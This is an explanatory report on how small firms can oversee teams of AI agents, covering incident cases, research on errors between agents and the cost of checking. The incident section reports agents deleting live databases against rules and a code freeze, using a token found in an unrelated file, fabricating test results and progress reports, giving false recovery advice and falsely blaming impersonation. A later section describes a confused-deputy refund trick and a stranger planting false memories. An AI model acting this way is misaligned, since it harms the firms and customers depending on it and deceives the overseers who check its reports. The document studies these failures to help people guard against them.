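Not every product offers a record as full as a transcript. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Tag, its product for organisations, has no log of every action and who asked for it. The export of network activity can also miss requests, so Anthropic advises checking the connected service's own log as well. Full transcripts require the Enterprise plan and an additional feature, so a small firm on a cheaper plan might have no transcript to read, however skilled its owner is.

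For the refund, the payment company's website is the most useful record for a non-expert because it shows the result in ordinary terms and the agent didn't write it. The same is true of the bank statement, the email account's sent folder and the supplier's order confirmations. But the owner has to check each of them separately, while the agents' summaries arrive in one place.

### The case for departments

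Despite these limits, there are good reasons to organise agents as departments, starting with familiarity. An owner who has never configured software still knows roughly what a bookkeeper should and shouldn't do. When each agent has a stated job, the owner can more easily notice an unexpected action, such as the marketing agent changing a supplier's bank details. Paperclip's homepage presents its organisation chart, tickets and delegation as a replacement for disorganised folders of agent settings.

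Departments also limit the size of each task. Every Paperclip task links back to the goal it serves, so the owner can find out why an agent is writing to a particular supplier. If the marketing agent starts sending odd emails, the owner can pause it without also stopping customer service, which would be impossible if a single agent did everything.

Giving each agent its own budget makes problems easier to locate. Paperclip's suggested budgets are $10 to $25 a month for an agent that carries out tasks and $30 to $50 for the CEO agent. If the shop's bill doubles, the owner can see which agent caused the increase and cap its spending without stopping the other four.

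Symphony instead hides the division of work behind one conversation. That's simpler for an owner who only wants a booking confirmed or an invoice sent. Wix describes agents taking over such repetitive tasks while the owner keeps final approval. But an owner who doesn't know which agent did what will find it harder to trace a mistake or switch off only the part that failed.

Arranging agents in an organisation chart doesn't mean that anyone checks their work. A task can pass from the CEO agent to a manager to a worker and back, with a comment at each stage, without anyone checking, for example, that a refund matches the order. Paperclip says it is not a code review tool and tells users to bring their own review process.

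Dividing agents into departments limits what each one can do only if their access is limited too. If the owner gives all five agents the same login to the shop's accounts, the marketing agent will be able to issue refunds, even though the chart shows five separate jobs.

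## What has gone wrong when small companies relied on agents?

There are few public accounts of agents failing at small companies, and most are about software. In two well-known accidents, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. The longest account of a whole team of agents comes from a journalist's start-up, where agents reported work that had never happened. All three owners described events in enough detail to show which of the five steps of oversight failed.

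### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Railway, a hosting company, stored PocketOS's data. Crane described the first 30 hours of the incident in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Leib (2026) covered the following days for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*.

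- Friday 24 April, afternoon: The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers don't use. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an access token, a digital key for sending commands to Railway. Its command deleted the live database in about nine seconds, and the backups that Crane could see disappeared too.
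- Ten minutes later: Crane had already contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".
- Saturday 25 April: People arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.
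- Sunday 26 April: Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Cooper later said this took 30 minutes once the two of them were in touch.
- Tuesday 28 April: Railway published its own account and announced that deletions through its programming interface would now wait 48 hours.

The "30 hours" in many headlines is the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then PocketOS was running again on old data, and it got the missing three months back about a day later. The recovery itself took half an hour, so Crane spent most of that time waiting for someone who could do it. His post had more than 6.8 million views within days, which may have helped him get attention that the furniture shop's owner could not count on.

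**Who was at fault** is still in dispute. Crane blamed both vendors, Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and the agent's written rules prohibited running them unless asked. Railway accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation and kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Crane had created the token only to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything.

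Railway accepted some of this criticism in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab writes that its process made it too easy to create a token with more access than the work required. But he says narrower tokens already existed, including some limited to a single project or environment. Crane had written that no such limits were available.

Even if Abdelwahab is right, a narrower token might not have saved the database. Crane needed the token for web domains, which probably belonged to the live service, so a token limited to the live environment could still have given access to the live data. Abdelwahab describes finer permissions only for outside applications that connect through a separate login system.

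Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" that had been given a token with full permissions. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* also partly blames the decision to give an agent access to live systems. Crane says he never handed over the token and that the agent went looking for one. But if an agent can search files, leaving a token in a readable file has much the same effect as handing it over.

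Cursor, the agent's vendor, and Anthropic, the model's developer, seem not to have joined the argument at the time. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when the data was recovered.

A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the mistake, but the agent used an older programming interface that lacked this delay. Railway had protected only the route that people normally took, which counts heavily against it. Crane told Leib that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

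Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent generated a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed instead of checking. Crane treated this as an admission on the record. Agents' explanations of their own actions are weak evidence of why they acted, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can produce text that appeases the user. The deletion command is much stronger evidence, because Crane and Railway both published it and agree on what it did.

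Crane saw the damage within minutes, so the first step of oversight worked, but only after the fact. Earlier, he had stored a token without understanding what it permitted. He couldn't judge the deletion beforehand because the agent never asked for approval, and nobody could have stopped it in the nine seconds it took. Only Railway could undo it, using off-site backups that Crane didn't know about.

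### Replit and Jason Lemkin

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, had a similar accident nine months earlier, in July 2025. He was building an application with the agent on Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing it, and posting about his progress on X.

After more than a week, Lemkin declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that Replit's rollback feature would not work in this case. Lemkin tried it anyway and got the data back.

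He already had reason to doubt the agent because, by his account, it had covered up bugs earlier in the project with made-up data and false test results. An owner who had seen less of this might have believed its advice about the rollback and started over.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began automatically separating each customer's test database from the live one. It also promised an easier way to restore backups and a planning mode that would let the agent discuss changes without making them. Until then, Lemkin's freeze had existed only as text in a conversation, with no setting to enforce it.

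As at PocketOS, the step that failed was stopping and undoing. In both cases, the owner had reason to think the data was gone when it still existed. The agent told Lemkin it was gone. At PocketOS, according to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. It took a technically confident founder to keep trying to recover the data.

### HurumoAI

Evan Ratliff, a journalist, set up HurumoAI in the summer of 2025 to find out whether agents could run a company, and told the story in his podcast, Shell Game. The five agents had names and voices. Kyle was chief executive, Megan ran marketing and sales, Ash ran technology, Jennifer handled staff and Tyler was a junior salesman. Shell Game's *Outdoor Debugging* (2025) explains how Ratliff built them on Lindy, a platform for creating agents, with help from Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student who does AI research.

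The agents could make phone calls, send emails and post in Slack, a workplace chat program. Each had a "memory", a Google document that recorded what it had done. Ratliff could read all of this, so he had far more information than an owner who receives only a morning summary.

At the startup described in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the agents at first did nothing unless a message or a calendar event triggered them. Then they were hard to stop, because each reply triggered another. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours and used up $30 of credits.

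#### How Ratliff found the invented reports

A couple of months in, Ratliff added calendar events that prompted the agents to act and check in with one another. In Shell Game's *The Startup Chronicles* (2025), the Ash agent phones him unexpectedly to report progress on the company's app. It says that user testing finished on Friday with positive feedback, that someone called Alex improved mobile performance by about 40% in a day, and that marketing materials from Sarah are ready for review.

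None of this had happened, and the company had no Alex or Sarah. Ratliff realised at once, without any log or technical test, because he knew that there had been no user testing and that the system Ash described did not exist. If the furniture shop's purchasing agent reported that a supplier had promised 12 table legs by Thursday, the owner could not tell from their own knowledge whether this was true and would have to phone the supplier.

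Ratliff added an instruction to state only facts in the agent's memory, but the agent kept making things up. Part of the problem was that the memory itself contained made-up details. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he explains that he gave the Kyle agent only a basic role. When asked about its past, the agent made up a Stanford education and a career in financial technology. Those details went into its memory document, and it repeated them as facts from then on.

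Ratliff said in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up. This was a rough impression, and it includes only the fabrications he noticed. Even so, a rate like that would make every report doubtful. If one report in ten is false and the errors are independent, a batch of ten has about a 65% chance of including at least one false report (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

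#### The call to a job applicant

The worst incident involved someone outside the company. HurumoAI advertised for a human intern, and Ratliff set up the Jennifer agent to handle the roughly 300 applications. One applicant found the Kyle agent's email address on the company's website and wrote to it on a Sunday afternoon. The Kyle agent had no instructions for hiring, but it offered her an interview for 11 the next morning.

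Ratliff saw the arrangement and let it go ahead. At 9:30 that night, the agent phoned the applicant and began interviewing her. The call lasted only a minute because Ratliff happened to have left a time limit on the agent's phone system after a test.

The applicant emailed to ask whether Kyle had authorised the call and said she hadn't enjoyed it. The agent replied that somebody must have been impersonating it and promised her a "direct human conversation" the next day. It then posted about the incident to the whole company, which is how Ratliff found out. He made it email her again to admit the truth, apologise and cancel the interview.

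The human overseer's misjudgement partly caused this incident. Ratliff had the information and the power to cancel the interview on Sunday, but he underestimated what the agent might do before Monday. Nobody was on duty that evening either, and in a company with one human, the fifth step of oversight stops whenever that person goes offline.

#### What he changed

Ratliff learned which prompts and triggers set off long chains of messages, and he limited how often each agent could reply in a conversation. Bohacek wrote a program to run meetings with a fixed number of turns. Ratliff also told the agents not to give away confidential information, because they would otherwise help almost anyone who wrote to them. A stranger who pretended to know the Kyle agent could still get it to "remember" a trip together that never happened, and the agent would then save the false memory.

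The system still needed human upkeep. Shell Game's *Launch* (2026) describes how Ratliff periodically went through hundreds of pages of the agents' memories to remove falsehoods. By then he had exchanged thousands of emails with the agents, and he doubted they were more efficient than human co-founders would have been.

Lindy's own figures were more favorable. In one of its weekly emails, Lindy told Ratliff that the agents had saved his team 21 hours and 40 minutes across 326 tasks, or about four minutes per task. Ratliff thought how Lindy calculated this was debatable. A figure for time saved also doesn't help an owner much unless it subtracts the time spent checking the agents' work.

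#### What the agents achieved

Under close direction, the agents did produce useful work. Rock-Torcivia reports that they had a working prototype within three months. The app, Sloth Surf, browses the web for people tempted to procrastinate and emails them a summary. Ratliff didn't write any of its code, though he moved code between programs and Bohacek helped put the app online.

The agents were also good at sorting applications, arranging appointments and doing bulk research. In about 15 minutes, the Kyle agent could compile a list of investors, find their email addresses and write to them. Some addresses were wrong, but Ratliff thought a human assistant would have made similar mistakes. The tasks that took him longer to delegate than to do himself needed continuing judgement. For example, when people suggested features for the app, an agent with the necessary access would simply start building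 them.

Sloth Surf launched in beta in early November 2025 and had about 2,000 users by the middle of the month. The app had only a couple of hundred users before the podcast publicised it, so the total is weak evidence of how well agents can run a company. HurumoAI had earned no money and attracted no investment when Ratliff spoke to *Scientific American*. The agents cost nearly $1,000 a month in fees to Lindy, which is cheap compared with staff.

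HurumoAI is the company most like the furniture shop, because it had several agents with separate jobs and one human in charge. But Ratliff was making a podcast, and he encouraged some of the strange behaviour that a shop owner would try to prevent. He also gave the agents human personas, which may have led them to invent human histories. He warns listeners of *Clearer Thinking* that nobody can really interpret an agent experiment without seeing the full prompt, and that applies to his own. The agents ran largely on models from 2025, so newer models may invent things at a different rate.

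### Customer service, advertising and payments

The accounts from other departments are shorter and harder to assess. In April 2025, an AI support agent at Anysphere, the start-up that makes Cursor, told customers that their subscriptions covered only one device. By the time Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy, some customers had announced that they were cancelling. No one at the company had noticed the error before customers received it, and each reply would have looked like ordinary customer service to someone who didn't know the real policy.

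Small businesses can also suffer from other people's agents. Spencer Greenberg, the host of *Clearer Thinking*, tried to book a table through a website and set off an AI agent by mistake. The agent kept phoning a Thai restaurant for two days while he looked for a way to turn it off. Greenberg has programmed since he was 13, so his difficulty probably came more from the service than from a lack of skill.

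In advertising, the most prominent allegations concern MEDVi, a tiny company celebrated in the press for its growth. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* cites a report by The Decoder, a technology site, that MEDVi had apparently used AI to create fake doctor profiles, fabricated videos and before-and-after comparisons. The allegations leave open whether an agent produced the material unprompted or someone at the company asked for it. An owner's checks can catch a misleading advert that an agent came up with, but they won't help if the company wants the advert.

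Detailed public accounts of a small firm's agent paying the wrong supplier or entering the wrong tax code are hard to find. This could mean that few firms let agents handle money, that the agents do it well, or that firms haven't noticed the errors or wanted to publish them.

**Firms that had no serious trouble** are hard to find as well, because uneventful use is rarely reported. Much of the positive evidence comes from people who sell agents. Ben Cera, for example, runs Polsia with agents, but Polsia is also his product. Flo Crivello, the founder of Lindy, told Ratliff that his own agents often did unexpected things and that this was "more good than bad". When a visitor stuck outside a locked door emailed for help, the scheduling agent texted Crivello, though he had never told it to.

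Some customers who have had accidents also remain enthusiastic. Days after losing his database, Crane told Leib that he would keep using AI every day and that "you'd be stupid not to". Crane is only one founder, and he got his data back, but he had less reason than a vendor to play down the risk.

### How far to trust incident reports

The main facts about PocketOS and Replit are fairly well established, because in each case the company with the most to lose confirmed the deletion. The evidence about HurumoAI comes mostly from Ratliff's account, though he recorded and broadcast many of the conversations. Databases and news stories that repeat such accounts are weaker evidence.

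The AI-generated summary of *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but leaves out the recovery. It also lists real estate as one of the industries involved, although PocketOS serves car rental firms. Leib's otherwise careful story describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, but the two companies are separate.

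Heavy coverage can also make one accident look like several. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* groups several reports on PocketOS into a single incident, which avoids counting it more than once. But most of those reports are based on the same post by Crane, so they add little independent evidence. Crane's list of earlier Cursor accidents is also limited as evidence, because he compiled it from other people's accounts while in a dispute with the company. The list includes a deletion that cost $57,000 and a user who lost a dissertation.

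Other accidents get little attention. *AI agent replaced my data volume* is a thread on the customer forum of Railway, a hosting company, where one of the company's replies is a bulk message about a service outage. If no founder writes a detailed public account, there may be nothing for a journalist to report or a database to record.

These reports show that a capable model with written safety rules can still delete a live database, and that an agent can describe work in convincing detail without having done it. They don't show how likely an accident is, because the number of small firms using agents and the number of accidents are both unknown. Suppose ten small firms had lost a database to an agent. That would be 1% of firms if 1,000 were using such agents, but only 0.01% if 100,000 were.

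The people in these cases also had more technical knowledge or help than most owners. Crane could explain Railway's permissions in detail, Lemkin knew enough to test the rollback himself, and Ratliff had an AI researcher on call. A shop owner might take longer to find the cause of a failure and might accept a wrong answer about whether data can be recovered. But the furniture shop doesn't develop software, so its agents may have fewer chances to delete a live database. Its owner has more to learn from the invented progress reports at HurumoAI and the imaginary policy at Anysphere than from the nine-second deletion.

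Obvious failures are also much easier to document than subtle ones. Crane's customers noticed the missing reservations as soon as people arrived to collect their cars. If the shop's bookkeeping agent put the wrong tax code on every tenth invoice, no customer would complain and the software would keep working. The owner might first hear of it from the accountant months later, and probably wouldn't write a post about it.

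## Which errors arise between agents?

An agent that passes every test on its own can still fail in a team. Suppose the furniture shop's owner tests two agents separately. The purchasing agent orders more stock when sales are likely to rise, and the marketing agent raises prices when a product is in demand, so both pass. Then a garden table becomes popular on social media. The purchasing agent orders 80 more, the marketing agent raises the price by half, and sales collapse just as the tables arrive. Reid and colleagues gave a similar example about games consoles in their 2025 report on agent teams run by one organisation.

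Neither agent's test included the other agent's action, so separate tests could not have revealed the problem. A follow-up to that report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), adds that failures between agents often take several rounds of messages to develop. It recommends running all the agents together in a test environment, set up as the firm will use them.

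### Errors that agents pass along

The shop has 12 oak tables, but the purchasing agent misreads a spreadsheet and records 120. The marketing agent advertises a clearance sale, the customer service agent promises next-day delivery, and the purchasing agent stops reordering. Each action looks reasonable to anyone who sees only the stock record.

Later agents seldom correct such mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned the work, a second carried it out and a third criticised it. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

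Repetition can make an error more convincing. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions and measured how many agents adopted it. In teams arranged as a chain, the error spread from one agent to the next. Their model treats each mention by another agent as another chance for an agent to adopt the error. If each mention had a 30% chance of convincing an agent, for example, three mentions would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³), even if all three came from the same misread spreadsheet.

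Small error rates also add up across hand-offs. Suppose a job involves five hand-offs and each is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and no agent repairs them, about 9.6% of jobs go wrong (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). If the errors all fell on the same difficult jobs, only 2% would go wrong.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' activity. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

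### Misread hand-offs

A hand-off can fail even when the sending agent makes no mistake. Suppose the customer service agent writes, "Customer needs a new leg for the oak table." The purchasing agent orders one for the current model, but the customer owns an older table with thicker legs. The message was accurate but incomplete, and the purchasing agent guessed instead of asking.

Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure in more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In one breakdown of their results, from *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of the failures came from how people had specified the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from misalignment between agents, including lost information and conflicting assumptions. The rest involved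 poor checking or stopping at the wrong time.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) measured hand-offs more directly. They simulated about 7,950 customer service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using either a single agent or a team. In the team, a coordinating agent talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a third agent advised on company policy. All three used the same model.

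When the coordinating agent ordered changes to records, the database agent carried out only 25% of the orders exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that did not exist and 19% used the wrong names for pieces of information, but the software corrected both kinds of error. A further 41% ended in a refusal or a report back to the coordinating agent.

Much of this happened because the coordinating agent could not see the database agent's list of tools. When Yang and Shi gave it the list in a small test, 13 of 18 orders (72%) went through as written. A shop owner connecting five agents could easily make the same mistake. Without the list, even a stronger model would have to guess tool names, though it might guess correctly more often.

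### Agents that agree too easily

Suppose the coordinating agent asks whether the shop should stock more garden furniture. The marketing agent answers first, reporting that demand is rising. The purchasing agent has sales figures that show demand falling, but it changes its answer after reading the marketing agent's message, and the owner receives a unanimous recommendation.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 discussions between agents that ended in a wrong answer. The agents used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and answered questions on subjects including medicine, finance, coding and ethics. In 94.9% of these discussions the agents failed to correct an error or recover from it, and in 83.4% they had problems reaching a decision, such as agreeing too early.

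Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 discussions that ended in the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed discussions, at 35%. But agents stuck to a wrong way of seeing the problem in 60% of the failed discussions and only 8% of the successful ones. Problems with agreement became more common in the second round, after the agents had read each other's answers.

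Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. But on questions that required facts from several documents, letting the agents search for documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. The shop would probably gain more from an agent that looks up last year's garden furniture sales than from another agent that comments on the plan.

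Agents can also turn a false belief into something that looks like a record. In mid-2025, agents from several AI companies were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people. When it asked a Claude agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

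HurumoAI's agents had also saved invented details and repeated them later, but in AI Village the invention spread between agents through a shared folder. Using models from different companies did not prevent this. A shop's shared stock list or customer file could spread errors in the same way.

### Departments with conflicting goals

The owner might tell the customer service agent to keep customers happy and the bookkeeping agent to protect profits. A customer complains about a scratch, and the customer service agent promises a $60 refund. The bookkeeping agent holds the payment because the refund would make the sale lose money. The customer complains again, and the customer service agent promises $80.

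Both agents are following their instructions, but the owner has given them no rule for settling the conflict. Reid and colleagues (2025) rate this risk as higher when departmental agents work mostly on their own than when one coordinating agent directs them. Their report relies on reasoning and invented examples, and experiments on conflicting goals within a single firm are hard to find, so it is unclear how often such conflicts happen or how much they cost.

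### Shared blind spots

An owner who cannot read every message might add an agent to check the others' work. In the example with five hand-offs, 9.6% of jobs went wrong. A checking agent that catches 80% of these leaves 1.9% of all jobs wrong (9.6% × 0.2). If it tends to miss the same errors as the agents it checks and catches only 30%, it leaves 6.7% wrong. These catch rates are also illustrative. At the shop, the bookkeeping agent might choose the wrong tax code because its model learned an outdated rule, and a checking agent with the same model could approve the code for the same reason.

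Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models cited by Reid and colleagues, found that when two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On one of the study's tests, random wrong answers would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same developer matched more often, as did more accurate models.

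Adding more checkers therefore helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of that quality would almost never have been wrong together.

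A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

#### Does a different model help?

Reid and colleagues recommend mixing models, especially when one checks another's work. Two studies provide some support for this. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model it tested on questions about medical images was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), separate review sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions with different models.

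But a different model is not necessarily a better checker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the worker accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. With independent errors, both would accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.3, that rises to 2.5%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 brings it down to 1.8%, while keeping the correlation at 0.3 and using a checker that accepts only 2% of false claims brings it down to 1.5%.

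Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in their tests of 15 open-weight models. They used each model's internal activity, rather than its written answers, to judge which claims it accepted. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' activity, that share rose slightly. When an owner chooses a checking agent, its accuracy on the task probably matters more than which company made it.

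A checking agent can be useful even if it runs on the same model as the worker, as long as it does something different. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes the benefit to a narrower task and fresh evidence. For example, a checking agent that compares each refund with the original order could find a mistake that the bookkeeping agent missed. It would have much less evidence if it only reread the bookkeeping agent's explanation.

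### One agent or a team?

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four team designs on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave each design the same computing budget. On average the teams did about as well as the single agent (−0.3%), but the results ranged from 80.8% better to 70% worse. The table shows their results for teams with a coordinating agent, which is the design most like the furniture shop's. It also includes one result from Yang and Shi.

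| Task | Source | One agent succeeded | Team succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | Kim and colleagues | 35% | 63% |
| Common office tasks | Kim and colleagues | 63% | 62% |
| Fixing software | Kim and colleagues | 52% | 51% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | Kim and colleagues | 57% | 28% |
| Retail customer service, with GPT-5 mini | Yang and Shi | 76% | 48% |

The financial research suited a team because agents could work on separate parts at the same time. One read regulatory news, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. The team split up jobs that a single agent could finish in three steps, and used up its budget on messages. At the shop, agents could divide the work of comparing prices from 30 timber suppliers, but the steps in handling a complaint tend to depend on earlier ones.

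The customer service results, which are the closest to the shop's own work, are discouraging. Yang and Shi's team of agents did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In retail, the team scored 23 to 55 percentage points lower than the single agent with the four OpenAI and Google models. It also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, the sort of error a second agent might be expected to catch.

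Some of the gap came from the experiment's design. The coordinating agent lacked the list of tools, and the team had a limit on how much text it could generate. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in three of the comparisons, the team at best matched the single agent, while generating 5.5 times as much text. Most of the models were also small and inexpensive. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this team than against teams in general.

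Studies that favour teams often unfairly compare several agents with one quick answer from a single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies to see how teams compared when the single agent could make several attempts or use a similar amount of computing. Teams had beaten one quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the team lost its advantage when the single agent could answer several times and combine the results. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five separate answers 74.7%. Across the fairer comparisons, teams trailed by about 4 percentage points on average.

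### What stronger models change

More reliable agents make fewer mistakes for others to pass along. If each of the five hand-offs were right 99.5% of the time instead of 98%, 2.5% of jobs would go wrong even without a checking agent. That is much lower than the 6.7% that still went wrong with the checker that had shared blind spots.

Stronger models also need less correction from a team. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tested a team that checked and repaired formal design documents for software. The team raised the share of valid documents from 50% to 100% with DeepSeek-V4 and from 0% to 80% with Qwen3-max. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced valid documents every time without the team.

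*CUAWright* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol already checked their own answers when they operated a computer. A single agent did as well as a team, and the team took longer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the median task took a team 151 turns and a single agent 101.

It is less clear that stronger models reduce the errors between agents. More accurate models have more correlated errors. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) also found that a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler, so a checker catches a smaller share of them. In Yang and Shi's retail tests, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate on its own (80%), but its team had the lowest (25%).

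Replacing a model can also disrupt a working team of agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed developers who kept old models running because newer ones could break the existing workflow. Their survey of 86 deployed agent systems, many at larger organisations, suggests that developers prefer simple designs. In 68% of the systems, agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

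Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments, so agents probably make fewer individual mistakes now than the figures suggest. Switching to stronger models is less likely to fix problems that come from the setup, such as a missing list of tools or incompatible instructions from two departments.

### When a team is safer

The best safety reason for using a team is still that each agent can have its own permissions. A stranger who tricks the shop's customer service agent can do less damage if that agent has no access to the bank account.

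An agent without permission to do something can ask an agent that has it. Reid and colleagues call this the "confused deputy" problem. If a stranger persuades the customer service agent to request a $400 refund, the bookkeeping agent may treat the request as legitimate because it came from another of the firm's agents. Giving agents separate permissions helps only if something checks each request against the rules before the refund is paid.

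A second agent is also more useful when it has information that the first one lacks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows mathematically that agents who start with the same information and consult no outside source cannot gain any more by talking to one another. Agents with different information still have to share and use it. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, each agent held only part of the evidence for a question with four possible answers, and the team did worse than random guessing.

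For the complaint about the cracked table leg, a single agent could read the message, look up the order and draft a request for the right part. That would avoid several hand-offs, any of which could lose the table's model number. The refund is better left to a separate agent or an ordinary program with access to the original order and the ability to reject any amount above what the customer paid.

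## How much agent work can one person check?

To check an agent's action properly, the furniture shop's owner has to open the record, work out what should have happened and compare the two. Checking the day's 200 actions at two minutes each would take 400 minutes. The owner has 60 minutes, enough to check 30.

Suppose the agents take 200 actions a day and get 2% of them wrong, which makes four errors a day, and the owner notices half of the errors in the actions they check. If the owner checks 30 random actions a day, those will contain 0.6 errors on average, and the owner will catch 0.3. Over ten working days, they would catch three errors and miss 37.

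### What an hour of checking is worth

Some errors cost far more than others, so the owner can do better than a random sample. Suppose 20 of the 200 actions are irreversible, such as paying a supplier or ordering timber cut to size. An error in one of those costs $2,000, and an error in any other action costs $20. Without any checking, the expected loss (the average cost of errors per day) is

(20 × 0.02 × $2,000) + (180 × 0.02 × $20) = $800 + $72 = $872

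Randomly checking 15% of the actions catches half of the errors in that 15%, so it prevents 7.5% of the loss, or about $65. If the owner instead spends three minutes on each of the 20 irreversible actions, they prevent half of the $800 loss from those actions, or $400.

| Use of the hour | Errors caught per day | Loss prevented | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | $0 | $872 |
| 30 random actions, two minutes each | 0.3 | $65 | $807 |
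| All 200 actions, 18 seconds each, if a glance finds 10% of errors | 0.4 | $87 | $785 |
| The 20 irreversible actions, three minutes each | 0.2 | $400 | $472 |

The best use of the hour catches the fewest errors. An owner who counted only the mistakes they found would choose the wrong method.

All of these inputs are assumptions. Halving the error rate would halve every dollar figure but leave the ranking the same. The gap in cost between irreversible errors and other errors matters more because it can change the ranking. If every error cost $20, random checking would beat checking the irreversible actions because it catches more errors. But if irreversible errors cost more than about $32 each and other errors still cost $20, checking the irreversible actions would be better.

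The owner also has to know which actions are irreversible. If they recognised only 10 of the 20, the hour of checking would prevent a little over $200 in losses. And they have to check before the agent acts, because reading about a wrong payment that evening prevents almost none of the loss.

Once the owner has covered the costly actions, checking ordinary ones is worth little. If two minutes were enough for each irreversible action, the owner could use the remaining 20 minutes to check 10 ordinary ones, which would prevent about $2 of losses. Using that time to raise the detection rate on the costly actions from 50% to 51% would prevent $8. Checking a small random sample is still useful for estimating the error rate and finding costly actions the owner had overlooked.

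### Why people miss errors

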